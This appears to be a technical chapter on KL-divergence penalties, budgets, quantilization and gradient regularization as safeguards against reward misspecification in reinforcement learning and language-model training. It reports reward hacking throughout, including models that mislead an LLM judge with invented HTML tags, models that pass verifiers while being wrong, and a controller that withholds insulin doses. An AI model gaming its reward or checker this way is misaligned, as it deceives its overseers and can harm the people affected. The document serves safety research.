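A KL penalty discourages divergence from the reference policy but does not cap it. Suppose the exploit's proxy reward in the example were 100 instead of 10. A policy that always chose the exploit would still diverge from the reference by only 9.2 nats, so at β = 1 the penalty would subtract 9.2 from the objective while the proxy reward rose by about 99. Keeping the exploit no more likely than the ordinary action would take a β of about 11. At that β, the odds of the good action against the ordinary one rise by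 only about 10%, and the agent is hardly better than one that imitates the reference policy.

Cohen et al. ran into this problem when training a language model with a constant penalty per token (a token is a word or part of one). Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty was too small to matter. When they raised it enough to stop that, the agent never learned anything useful. He et al. report a different problem with image generators. As the model improves and moves away from a fixed reference, the penalty can come to dominate training and slow it down. They therefore penalize only the roughly 10% of images whose proxy scores look most suspicious when compared with other reward models' scores. They also occasionally replace the reference with a recent copy of the agent, which means there is no longer a fixed limit on drift.

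A *KL budget* caps the total divergence instead. The best policy within a budget usually has the same exponential form as before, with β set so that the policy uses the whole budget. If an exploit's proxy reward becomes ten times as large, a fixed β lets the agent diverge further, while under a budget β rises to keep the divergence within the cap. In the three-action example, a budget of 1 nat keeps the exploit's probability below 16% whatever its proxy reward.

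Cohen and colleagues limited their agent to a KL budget of 10 nats per conversation in some runs and 20 in others. At each token, the network output the fraction of the remaining budget to use. The program then blended the agent's preferred probabilities with the reference policy's until the blend's divergence from the reference equaled that amount. After the agent picked a token, the program reduced the budget by the logarithm of the ratio of the agent's probability for that token to the reference's.

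A cruder way to limit divergence is to stop training once it reaches a set level. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping early. In the findings it cites, training with a penalty led to higher proxy reward at the same divergence, but no higher true reward.

### How divergence adds up over a trajectory

A budget needs a rule for adding up the divergence of many decisions, which the *chain rule* for KL divergence supplies. The probability of a whole trajectory is a product of two sorts of factor: the policy's probabilities of choosing each action, and the environment's probabilities of responding as it does. If the agent and the reference face the same environment, the second sort cancels when one probability is divided by the other. The logarithm turns the remaining product into a sum, and averaging over the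 agent's trajectories gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_\pi\|P_{\pi_0})=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot|s_t)\big)\right]$$

Here P is the distribution over whole trajectories and s_t is the state at step t. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) gives the full proof. The total divergence is the expected sum of the per-step divergences in the states the agent reaches. The opposite order of the KL divergence would average over the states the reference reaches (*Decoupling KL and Trajectories*, 2026). Cohen and colleagues use a stricter total for their theory, taking the worst case over everything the agent might observe, so that the limit holds however the environment behaves.

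A cap on the total KL divergence permits different behavior from a cap on each step. Suppose the insulin controller is limited to 10 nats a day across its 480 doses, and the reference withholds each dose with probability 0.1. Withholding one dose for certain uses log 10, about 2.3 nats, so the controller can do this four times. It could instead use about 0.02 nats on every dose, which would raise the probability of withholding from 10% to 16.6% throughout the day and the number of doses withheld from 48 to about 80. A cap of 0.021 nats on each step would forbid the four certain omissions but allow the higher probability throughout the day.

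The drift adds little to the penalty because, near the reference, divergence grows with the square of the change. Halving a small shift in probability cuts its divergence to about a quarter, so spreading a change over many small shifts adds far less divergence than making a few large ones. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, use this quadratic approximation as the penalty when steering a language model, and warn that it is reliable only for small changes.

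A per-step cap alone lets the total KL divergence grow for as long as the agent runs. A cap on the total lets the agent save its allowance for later, so an agent that behaves exactly like the reference all morning can still use the whole day's allowance at noon. Cohen and colleagues advise people who train language models to watch the total divergence, not the divergence per token, because an agent can diverge sharply on a few early tokens and change everything that follows.

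*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) notes that developers commonly estimate the divergence of a whole text by adding up estimates for its tokens, which the chain rule justifies. Training on that sum is harder to get right. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) describes a popular method that works out how to reduce each token's divergence separately and adds up the results. This leaves out how an early token changes which later texts the model reaches, and therefore how much divergence it incurs there. Entesari and colleagues show that the exact calculation contains an extra term for this effect, and that the term is negligible only while the agent stays close to the reference.

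A language-model agent can express the same command in many different texts. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) shows that the divergence over texts equals the divergence over commands plus a term for wording those commands differently from the reference. This term can't be negative, so a limit on the divergence over texts also limits the divergence over commands. An agent whose reward depends only on the command does best to keep the reference's wording and use all the allowed divergence to change which commands it gives.

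### How likely a bad event can become

The same reasoning works for a much coarser description of behaviour, which records only whether some bad event happens. Let the event have probability p₀ under the reference and p under the agent. Ignoring all other details can only reduce the divergence, so

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_0)\;\ge\;p\log\frac{p}{p_0}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-p_0}$$

*ThinkSafe* (2026) shows that the full divergence equals the right-hand side of the inequality plus two nonnegative terms, which measure how differently the agent and the reference behave in cases where the event happens and in cases where it doesn't. An agent can make both terms zero by changing only how often the event happens and otherwise acting as the reference would. The right-hand side is therefore the smallest divergence needed to give the event a particular probability when the agent's own choices decide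 whether it happens. If chance or other people also affect whether it happens, the divergence needed can be larger.

*Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) notes that the right-hand side increases with p when p is above p₀. It reaches log(1/p₀) at p = 1, so an agent can make an event certain with a KL divergence of log(1/p₀) nats. With 10 nats, it can do this for anything the reference does at least once in e^10, or about 22,026, trials. At 0.01 nats per dose, the insulin controller accumulates 4.8 nats in a day, enough to guarantee an event with a reference probability of about one in 120. In a week it accumulates 33.6 nats, enough for an event with a reference probability of about one in 390 trillion.

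Rarer events get less protection than one might expect. Simplifying the inequality gives an upper limit that is easy to work out by hand. For a budget of C nats,

$$p\;\le\;\frac{C+\log 2}{\log(1/p_0)}$$

This limit depends on p₀ only through a logarithm, so making an event a thousand times rarer, from one in a million to one in a billion, lowers the limit by only a third. *Learning Communities in the Presence of Errors* (2015), a paper about finding groups in networks, proves a looser bound with the same logarithm. A similar limit applies to harms that come in degrees, because the two-outcome inequality also holds for the average of any score between 0 and 1, according to a lemma in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (2020).

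Making a bad event likely takes as much KL divergence as making an equally rare good one likely. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) uses the same inequality to calculate how far a model must move from its reference to solve a mathematics problem that it rarely gets right. A KL budget that allows a brilliant one-in-22,026 solution also allows a disaster of the same rarity, and only the proxy reward determines which one the agent pursues.

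### Quantilization at the same divergence

Quantilization also has a cost in nats. Its cap of 1/q on each ratio means that no log-ratio exceeds log(1/q), so neither does their average, the KL divergence. A 1% quantilizer therefore uses at most log 100, or about 4.6 nats. Cohen and colleagues mention quantilization only as a closely related approach, so the comparison below is a direct calculation from the two definitions. It shows the highest probability that each rule allows for a rare event:

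| Probability under the reference | KL budget of 1 nat | KL budget of 4.6 nats | KL budget of 10 nats | 1% quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 22% | 75% | 100% | 10% |
| 1 in a million | 9.5% | 38% | 76% | 0.01% |
| 1 in a billion | 5.9% | 25% | 52% | 0.00001% |

At the same 4.6 nats, a general policy can make a one-in-a-million event happen 38% of the time, about 3,800 times as often as the quantilizer can. Even a budget of 1 nat, which keeps the agent close to the reference on average, gives much less protection against very rare events.

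The gap arises because a KL budget limits the *average* log-ratio, while quantilization limits the *largest* ratio. Raising the probability of an event from one in a million to 38% makes it about 380,000 times as likely, a log-ratio of 12.9. Because the event happens only 38% of the time, it adds 4.9 nats to the average. In the other 62% of cases, the agent does what the reference would do, only less often, so the log-ratio is negative and subtracts 0.3 nats. A limit on the largest ratio would reject this policy. Chi-squared divergence, which averages the ratios instead of their logarithms, falls between the two in strictness.

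The same holds in the three-action example. The 10% quantilizer takes the exploit 0.1% of the time, and its KL divergence from the reference policy is log 10, or 2.3 nats. The policy with the highest proxy reward at that divergence, which corresponds to a β of about 1.05, takes the exploit 31% of the time.

The guarantees on expected harm differ too. Taylor's bound for quantilizers requires only the reference's average hidden cost. The corresponding bound for KL divergence follows from the Donsker–Varadhan formula, which *Harnessing Distribution Ratio Estimators for Learning Agents with Quality and Diversity* (2020) states and proves. For a hidden cost c, it gives

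$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c]\;\le\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_0)+\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{c}\big]$$

To use this guarantee, designers need to know the average of e^c under the reference policy. A rare disaster that hardly affects the average cost can dominate the average of e^c, which may even be infinite when costs are heavy-tailed. So knowing that the reference policy does little harm on average is enough for Taylor's guarantee but not for this one.

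Quantilization still isn't the better choice in practice, because developers know how to train large models with a KL penalty but not yet how to train a true quantilizer. A total KL budget also accounts for repetition, which per-step quantilization does not. For example, the controller that applies a 10% quantilizer to each of its 480 daily doses can withhold them all. Each withheld dose adds 2.3 nats, for a total of about 1,105 nats a day, so a daily budget of 10 nats would rule this out.

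### Why total variation distance is worse

If averaging log-ratios causes the trouble, one could instead limit a more direct measure of the difference between policies, such as *total variation distance*. This is the largest gap between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of outcomes. With a limit of 0.1, the agent can't make any set of outcomes more than ten percentage points more likely than the reference policy does.

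Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent under such a limit makes an action more likely than the reference does only if that action is optimal for the proxy reward. If the agent had raised the probability of a less rewarding action, it could shift a little of that increase to an optimal one. This would raise the expected reward without increasing the distance from the reference, so the original policy can't have been the best one allowed.

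In the three-action example with a total variation limit of 0.1, the best policy moves ten percentage points from the ordinary action to the exploit. The good action stays at 9.99%, and the exploit rises from 0.01% to 10.01%. The increase would be just as large if the exploit's reference probability were one in a billion, or zero. Total variation doesn't depend on how rare an action was under the reference policy, so the agent shifts as much probability as the limit allows to whichever action scores highest. This happens even when the reference policy perfectly imitates the people it models.

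A small limit on KL divergence also keeps total variation distance small. By Pinsker's inequality, which *ThinkSafe* derives, the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. A KL limit of 0.02 nats therefore keeps the probability of every event within ten percentage points of its reference value. The same limit is much tighter for rare events, and lets the agent raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event only to about 0.3%. A limit on total variation doesn't limit KL divergence, which can be infinite even when two policies are close in total variation.

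A finite KL budget rules out any action the reference policy never takes, however large the reward, because taking it would make the divergence infinite. Cohen and colleagues prefer KL divergence to total variation for safety for this reason. A KL penalty has the same effect, since multiplying a reference probability of zero by exp(r/β) still gives zero. The penalty also never removes an action that the reference might take. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows that if the reference gives every action some probability, so does the optimal policy.

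That second case is the usual one when the reference is a neural network. Language models normally compute their probabilities with a softmax, which gives every token at least a tiny chance. If the reference were the nurse from the earlier example, who never withholds a dose, no finite KL budget would let the agent withhold one. If the reference is instead a model of her that withholds 0.5% of doses, the agent can withhold a dose with probability 1 at a KL divergence of log 200, or 5.3 nats.

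## When the reward is wrong although the reference is sound

Designers may be entirely happy with their reference policy and still have a flawed proxy reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that an agent pursuing such a proxy can fail to do even a little better than the reference, even when a KL penalty keeps it extremely close to the reference and the proxy is right about most things. The paper splits the proxy reward U of a response into its true utility V and an error X, so that U = V + X. Whether pursuing U under a KL penalty raises V depends largely on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

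### Heavy and light tails

The tail of a distribution is the part that contains its extreme values. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x:

$$\lim_{x\to\infty}e^{tx}\,\Pr(X>x)=\infty\quad\text{for all }t>0$$

Otherwise its tail is *light*. Normal and exponential distributions have light tails, while lognormal distributions and power laws, such as a distribution that exceeds x with probability 1/x², have heavy ones. When two independent draws from a heavy-tailed distribution add up to a very large total, one extreme draw usually accounts for most of it. Financial returns are a well-known example of heavy tails.

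### Raising the average score at almost no divergence

Suppose that under the reference policy the proxy reward exceeds x with probability 1/x², for any x above 1. Its average is then 2. The agent picks a high threshold t and makes responses that score above t more common, but otherwise behaves like the reference. At t = 1,000,000, the reference produces such a response once in a trillion times. If the agent raises this to 100/t, or one in 10,000, its KL divergence from the reference is

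$$10^{-4}\log\frac{10^{-4}}{10^{-12}}+(1-10^{-4})\log\frac{1-10^{-4}}{1-10^{-12}}\approx 0.0017\text{ nats}$$

Each of these responses scores over a million, so together they add more than 100 to the average proxy reward. With this particular tail they score two million on average, and the average proxy reward rises from 2 to about 202. A higher threshold gives the same gain for even less divergence:

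| Threshold t | Probability under the reference | Probability under the agent | KL, nats | Gain in average proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻² | 0.13 | 200 |
| 10⁶ | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁴ | 0.0017 | 200 |
| 10⁸ | 10⁻¹⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 0.00002 | 200 |

Raising the probability that the reward exceeds t to c/t requires a KL divergence of at most about c/t times the logarithm of one over the reference's probability of exceeding t. With a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the required divergence approaches zero as t rises. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that for any heavy-tailed reward, any target average reward and any positive KL limit, some distribution reaches the target within the limit.

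If the reference instead has an exponential tail, exceeding t with probability e^(−t), the logarithm is t, which cancels the t in c/t. A gain of c then requires a divergence of roughly c nats wherever the agent puts the threshold. The smallest divergence that adds 100 to the average is about 95 nats, over 50,000 times the divergence in the million-point example. The paper proves that, for light tails in general, a limited KL divergence allows only a limited gain, and that the gain goes to zero as the divergence does.

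### Why the agent may end up no better than the reference

These results about distributions of scores also apply to language models. Because the reward model scores the finished text, we can construct a new distribution over texts by multiplying the reference's probability of each text by one factor if it scores above t and by another if it doesn't. The next-token probabilities of this distribution define a policy. Texts with the same score keep their relative probabilities, so by the chain rule, the KL divergence between the policy and the reference equals the divergence between their distributions of scores.

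Now suppose the true utility has a light tail under the reference and only the error has a heavy one. A policy can then earn arbitrarily high proxy reward while its KL divergence approaches zero. But with so little divergence, its average utility cannot rise noticeably above the reference's. The paper calls this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The same weakness affects KL penalties on the states an agent visits.

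The word "catastrophic" suggests more damage than the theorem establishes. In the million-point example, the agent does what the reference would do in 9,999 cases out of 10,000. If very bad outcomes also have a light tail under the reference, the same argument limits how far average utility can fall. The optimization has then achieved nothing, but designers who were happy with the reference have lost little. A disaster requires heavy-tailed harms, so that making a few rare responses more common can add enormous average harm with negligible divergence. The proxy would also have to score those responses highly.

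The theorem also proves that certain policies exist without showing that training would find them. An agent still close to the reference would need about a trillion samples to produce one response above the million-point threshold. If training maximizes proxy reward minus an ordinary KL penalty, both terms will probably grow without limit, according to the paper, and utility might then grow too.

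Other ways of using KL divergence look more vulnerable to a wrong reward. If training maximizes a bounded function of the average proxy reward, minus the penalty, further reward soon adds almost nothing to the score. Reducing the divergence is then the only way to improve the score, and every near-optimal policy has about the same utility as the reference. The argument for a KL budget is more speculative. The paper describes a hypothetical agent that can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it exploits the proxy and how extreme the exploits are. Once the average proxy reward is very large, lowering answer quality barely reduces it and leaves more of the KL budget for more extreme exploits. Average utility would then probably end up near the reference's, though the paper doesn't prove this.

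Bounding the reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. Researchers who train agents on Atari games commonly clip each change in score to between −1 and 1. Clipping is harmless when extreme values are errors, but a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

### When the errors have light tails

If the error and the true utility are independent and light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, average utility rises without limit as the penalty weakens. Suppose both are normally distributed under the reference with mean zero, with variance 1 for utility and 4 for the error. The optimal policy raises the average of each by its variance divided by β. At β = 0.5, utility rises by 2 and the error by 8, and the KL divergence from the reference is 10 nats. At every β, a fifth of the proxy's gain is a gain in utility, so average utility rises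 with the proxy, but by less.

This is an odd sort of success for the penalty, because true utility would be even higher with a weaker penalty. The theorem is also stated slightly too broadly, for all light tails. With an exponential tail and a small enough β, the objective can grow without bound, so no optimal policy exists. The theorem does hold for tails that fall faster than every exponential, such as the normal distribution's.

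The same contrast appears when an agent draws at random from the reference's responses that score above a threshold, which is what a quantilizer does, apart from how it handles ties. If the errors are independent of utility and have a heavy enough tail, raising the threshold eventually brings average utility back to the reference's. Almost every response above a very high threshold is there because of a huge error, so such a high score is no evidence of quality. The quantilizer's cap of 1/q still limits harm, but making q very small weakens that limit and brings no benefit.

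### The tails of two reward models

To find out which case applies in practice, *Catastrophic Goodhart* tested two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and a medium one, Starling 7B-alpha. It scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. It also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences of at most 133 tokens generated by Llama 2 7B-chat, a far more realistic reference than random text.

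The rewards looked approximately normal for the small model on random tokens and for Starling on Llama's text. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail. Light-tailed rewards suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, because a heavy-tailed error and a heavy-tailed utility could in principle cancel out.

Random sampling reveals little about the most extreme scores, so the experiments also included an automated search for token sequences that Starling rates unusually highly. The best sequence found scored 2.2377, against an average of 0.3329 for Llama's text, but its log-probability under Llama was −1339.70. A policy that produced it 1% of the time and otherwise copied Llama would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats. The paper reports a resulting gain in average reward of 0.02571, but its own formula, 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329),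 gives 0.0190. The corrected figure slightly strengthens the paper's point that the gain is tiny for so much divergence. With the same 13.35 nats, an agent could instead keep only the best one in about 630,000 of Llama's responses.

The search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences, so sequences outside it could score much higher. Two reward models are also a small sample, and they provide no evidence about rewards from other sources, such as profits.

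### Overoptimization without heavy tails

Reward models can be unsafe to optimize even when the tails are light. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that if a language model's KL divergence from its reference grows too large, true performance starts to fall while the model is still optimizing the proxy. This is called *overoptimization*, and it has been the main empirical argument for keeping the divergence small.

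Such curves seem to conflict with the theorem that utility should keep rising when errors are light-tailed and independent of utility. *Catastrophic Goodhart* attributes the difference to the independence assumption. A policy that seeks out large errors may also produce features that people dislike, in which case errors and utility would not be independent. The reward models behind the 2023 curves may also have had heavy-tailed errors, or a better search might find heavy tails in the open models.

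An error that averages zero at every level of utility can still cause problems. In the paper's example, utility is normally distributed with a variance of 1, and the proxy is exact except for responses with utility between −1 and 1, whose errors have a variance of 4. These mediocre responses soon make up nearly all the top scores. The paper states that utility among the top scorers goes to 0 as the threshold rises. Direct calculation gives 1, the upper end of the noisy range, but either way utility stops improving while the proxy reward keeps climbing.

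A small change to the example produces an overoptimization curve. Let the noisy responses be the ones with utility between −3 and −2, which make up about 2% of what the reference writes. The optimal policies under a KL penalty are then as follows (direct calculations, not results from the paper):

| β | KL, nats | Average proxy reward | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0 | 0 |
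| 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| 0.4 | 8.8 | 5.0 | 0.3 |
| 1/3 | 20.9 | 9.5 | −1.9 |

At first the agent mostly moves towards better responses. Between β = 0.5 and β = 1/3 it switches to bad responses that the proxy overrates, and its utility falls well below the reference's. The proxy reward does not show where this switch happens. Unlike catastrophic Goodhart, this failure leaves the agent worse than a sound reference, and it can occur without heavy tails. A tight KL limit prevents it here, which fits the 2023 findings, but designers have to know where to set the limit.

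### Resetting the reference during training

Distance from the reference isn't the only thing that determines how much true reward an agent keeps. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied *reference resets*, in which training periodically replaces the reference with the current policy. If each round of training reaches its optimum, the effect on the final policy is easy to calculate. The first round multiplies the original reference's probabilities by exp(r/β), before rescaling. The second starts from that result and multiplies by the same factor again. After k rounds,

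$$\pi_k(a)\;\propto\;\pi_0(a)\,e^{k\,r(a)/\beta}$$

A single round with the weaker penalty β/k has the same optimum, so in theory resets should have no advantage over a weaker penalty.

The experiments used language models trained to summarize Reddit posts, with a large "gold" reward model standing in for true human preferences and a smaller learned one as the proxy. After about five resets, a run at β = 0.3 with resets every 200 steps should match a run at β = 0.06 without resets. By then the two had earned similar proxy rewards, but the run with resets had a much higher gold reward. No fixed β without resets could match it, and gradually lowering β during training closed only part of the gap.

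With resets, the smallest Pythia model (one billion parameters) produced summaries that beat the human-written ones 78.1% of the time according to the gold model, up from 62.2% with a fixed reference. Two other models improved by about 8 and 16 percentage points, while the fourth, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, did slightly worse with resets (82.0%) than with a fixed reference (82.5%).

Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to how training reaches its optimum. A peak in the proxy reward is sharp if a slight change to the policy loses much of the reward, and flat if it loses little. If true quality changes smoothly between similar responses, a sudden jump in the proxy must be an error, so sharp peaks are suspect. In their runs, the gradient, which measures how steeply the expected reward changes with the model's parameters, shrank late in each round, after the reward had levelled off, and the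 proxy became more accurate on the model's responses at about the same time. Each reset then started the next round from a policy for which the proxy was more reliable.

A moving reference still sets no limit on total drift, so these results don't make resets a stronger safeguard. The runs improved the true reward on a summarization task, but that doesn't rule out rare behaviour.

### Penalizing steepness instead of distance

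If flat peaks help, we can look for them directly with *gradient regularization*, which subtracts a multiple of the squared size of the gradient from the objective. To estimate how this penalty changes the update, Ackermann and colleagues compute the gradient, move the parameters slightly in that direction, compute the gradient again and compare the two. The method needs no reference policy and doesn't limit how far the model can move.

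Qwen 2.5 models were trained on AlpacaFarm, a set of instructions for chatbots, and GPT-4.1 Nano compared their answers with reference answers. The 3-billion-parameter model's win rate was 44.2% without regularization, 52.8% with a KL penalty, 49.2% with resets and 59.2% with gradient regularization. Gradient regularization also beat the KL penalty on the two smaller models, but by less than two percentage points.

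The theory behind the method assumes continuous actions, random variation around an average action, and a true reward that changes smoothly. Text fits these assumptions poorly. The method also doesn't help when the proxy is wrong over a broad, flat region. In the extreme case, a checker that accepts every answer produces no gradient, so the penalty is zero however many answers are wrong.

### When a verifier accepts wrong answers

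Reasoning models are usually trained with verifiers rather than learned models of human preference. A verifier is an automatic check, such as comparing an answer with a known solution or running a program against a set of tests. It often gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Such a reward is bounded, so catastrophic Goodhart can't occur, but a program may pass the tests and still be wrong.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses what a KL penalty can do about a wrong reward in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It assumes that the verifier accepts every correct answer and also some incorrect ones, called hacks. If training starts at the reference and follows the exact gradient, the penalized objective never falls, so the KL divergence can't exceed the rise in the acceptance rate divided by the penalty coefficient β. By Pinsker's inequality, this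 limits how far the probability of a hack can move from its probability under the reference.

This guarantee is weak at the penalty strengths used in practice. Suppose the reference's answers pass the verifier 33% of the time and β is 0.05, as in the mathematics runs by Ackermann and colleagues. The divergence could reach 0.67/0.05 = 13.4 nats, which is too large for Pinsker's inequality to give a useful limit on the probability of a hack. Guaranteeing that this probability stays within ten percentage points of the reference's using this inequality would require a β of about 34. The optimal policy would then pass only about 34% of the time, so training would have barely improved the agent.

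Even a small KL divergence limits only how far the probability of a hack moves, not the direction. Correct answers and hacks earn the same reward, so the formula for the optimal policy multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. If the reference gives correct answers 30% of the time and hacks 3% of the time, the optimum at β = 0.1 has about 91% correct answers and 9% hacks, about three times the reference's rate in each case. A sound reference still helps, because one that almost never hacks would keep hacks rare at this optimum.

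Actual training may not preserve the ratio, because one set of parameters produces every answer. Moya and colleagues show that, without a penalty, two effects determine whether hacks become a larger share of accepted answers:

- Hacks add to the training signal in proportion to their current share, so a large share tends to grow.
- Whatever makes correct answers more likely than rejected ones may favour hacks even more. This effect can also work the other way and shrink the share of hacks.

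They tested this by training Qwen2-0.5B to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. After 20 rounds of training, the model passed the verifier on 99.4% of test prompts but was correct on only 2.2%. However, the preliminary training had deliberately included as many hacks as correct answers, so the experiment shows how training can amplify an existing fault but doesn't show what happens when the reference is sound.

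The training record alone isn't enough to detect such errors. Suppose the verifier accepts the same answers in two worlds, but the correct answers in one are hacks in the other, and vice versa. The rewards are the same in both, so training produces the same record and the same model. Any method that uses only this record must make the same change in both worlds, and a change that reduces hacks in one reduces correct answers in the other. KL penalties and gradient regularization use only this record, so they can't guarantee fewer hacks with no loss of correct answers in every case. They may still work well on particular tasks, especially where designers know something about which answers are likely to be correct.

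Additional information about correctness has to come from outside. Moya and colleagues audit selected accepted answers to find out whether they are correct. Their method estimates which parameter changes would make the hacks found by the audits more likely, then changes the parameters in the opposite direction, leaving out any part of the change that would slow the rise in acceptance. On the digit task, it reached 97.2% correctness when every accepted answer was audited and 95.2% when a quarter were.

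Outside information is easier to get from a second evaluator, such as the extra reward models that He and colleagues use to find suspicious images. Comparing their scores with the original reward can catch only the errors that the extra models don't share.

### KL terms in published reasoning-model recipes

Developers no longer agree on whether to keep the penalty. GRPO, a widely used method that scores several answers to the same question against each other, originally included a KL term. Ackermann and colleagues write that the 2025 reports on two reasoning models, GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3, leave it out. They add that recent work with verifiers has generally done the same to let models move further from where they started. The 2025 report on Kimi K2 keeps the penalty to make training stable. *ProRL*, also from 2025, keeps it but resets the reference, because the penalty otherwise came to outweigh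 the reward. Direct Preference Optimization, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model, has no explicit KL term but indirectly optimizes the same penalized objective.

These reasons mostly concern speed, stability and final performance. None of them is an argument that the proxy reward is safe to maximize. Whether dropping the term does damage seems to depend on how easily the model can fool its checker. Ackermann and colleagues trained two Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. One version of the reward compared final answers by rule. In the other, a small language model judged the answers, with the correct solution in front of it. The table gives the share of test problems that each model really solved:

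| Training | 0.5B, rule | 1.5B, rule | 0.5B, judge | 1.5B, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularization | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

When the reward came from the rule, the KL penalty held back the smaller model and made almost no difference to the larger one, which supports the recipes that omit it. When the reward came from the judge, the larger model lost nearly all its ability without regularization, and the KL penalty prevented this. In an unregularized run with the smaller model, the answers filled with unnecessary brackets and invented HTML tags that misled the judge.

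The comparison probably understates what a KL penalty can do, because these runs used a single untuned β. The models are also far smaller than those in the published recipes. But the results suggest that developers who drop the penalty because a rule-based checker makes it unnecessary should reconsider that choice when a language model does the checking instead.

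## Familiar actions that lead to unfamiliar states

An agent can end up in states the reference policy almost never reaches, even when the reference is sound and the divergence at every step is small. The insulin controller reached such states through doses that each looked ordinary. Two small calculations show how this happens and when a KL limit prevents it.

### A slight bias over many steps

Suppose an agent moves one place left or right at each step along an endless line. The reference policy moves right with probability 0.5, and the agent does so with probability 0.6. The KL divergence at each step is

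$$0.6\log\frac{0.6}{0.5}+0.4\log\frac{0.4}{0.5}\approx 0.020\text{ nats}$$

After 1,000 steps, the agent is on average 200 places to the right of where it started. The reference policy is on average still at the start, with a standard deviation of about 32 places. It ends up at least 200 places to the right about once in seven billion runs.

| Steps | Agent's average distance | Reference's standard deviation | Distance in standard deviations | Total KL, nats |
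|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 10 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 31.6 | 6.3 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 100 | 20 | 201 |

The agent's distance grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the reference's spread grows only with the square root of that number. Any constant bias therefore eventually takes the agent outside the reference's usual range. Every case in the table stays within a limit of 0.021 nats per step.

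A cap on the total divergence limits the drift. By the Donsker–Varadhan formula, a budget of C nats ensures that the agent's average position differs from the reference's by at most √(2C) times the reference's standard deviation, regardless of how many steps the agent takes or how it spreads its departures across them. That is 1.4 standard deviations for a budget of 1 nat and 4.5 for a budget of 10.

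### One choice with lasting effects

Suppose the agent starts in a corridor, enters one of two rooms and never leaves. The reference policy enters the second room with probability 0.01 and the agent with probability 0.5, but they behave identically once inside either room. The agent's KL divergence from the reference is 1.61 nats at the choice of room and zero afterwards.

The size of the penalty depends on how the designers combine the steps. Reinforcement learning usually weights a reward t steps away by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor slightly below one. Multiplying these weights by 1 − γ makes them add up to one, which turns the sum into an average. If γ is 0.99, the choice at the door has a weight of 0.01, so the averaged action penalty is about 0.016 nats.

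To compare where the two policies spend their time, we need their *occupancy measures*. A policy's occupancy measure is the discounted share of time it spends in each state s taking each action a:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a)=\sum_{t\ge 0}(1-\gamma)\,\gamma^{t}\,\Pr\nolimits_{\pi}(s_t=s\text{ and }a_t=a)$$

The agent spends about half its time in the second room and the reference about 1%. The KL divergence between their occupancy measures is 1.61 nats, a hundred times the action penalty. The contrast with a reversible choice is just as important. Suppose everyone who enters the second room has to leave it after one step and stay in the first room from then on:

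| Effect of entering the second room | Action penalty | KL over states | KL over states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 0.016 | 1.598 | 1.614 |
| Undone after one step | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.031 |

The action penalty is the same for the permanent move and the harmless detour. Multiplying its coefficient by a hundred would make the penalty large enough to deter the permanent move, but it would penalize the detour just as heavily.

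In each row, the last column is the sum of the other two, because the divergence between two occupancy measures equals the divergence over states alone plus the average divergence over actions in the states the agent visits. *Versatile Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples via Regularized State-Occupancy Matching* (2022) proves that this equality always holds. An averaged action penalty leaves out the divergence over states, which here makes up 99% of the total for the permanent choice.

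### Why totals limit drift and averages may not

These examples don't contradict the chain rule. The total divergence over a trajectory covers everything that happens in it, including which states the agent reaches. Recording only where the agent was at one random moment discards information about the trajectory, and discarding information can't increase KL divergence. In *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019) use this to prove that the divergence over whole trajectories is at least as large as the divergence between the two policies' average distributions over states and actions.

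By the same reasoning, with discounting, the occupancy divergence is at most the averaged action penalty divided by 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, the divergence can be up to a hundred times the averaged penalty, and the permanent choice reaches that limit exactly. An average of 0.016 nats therefore makes the policy seem much safer than it is. The total, 1.61 nats, is a fair measure of the change in where the agent ends up.

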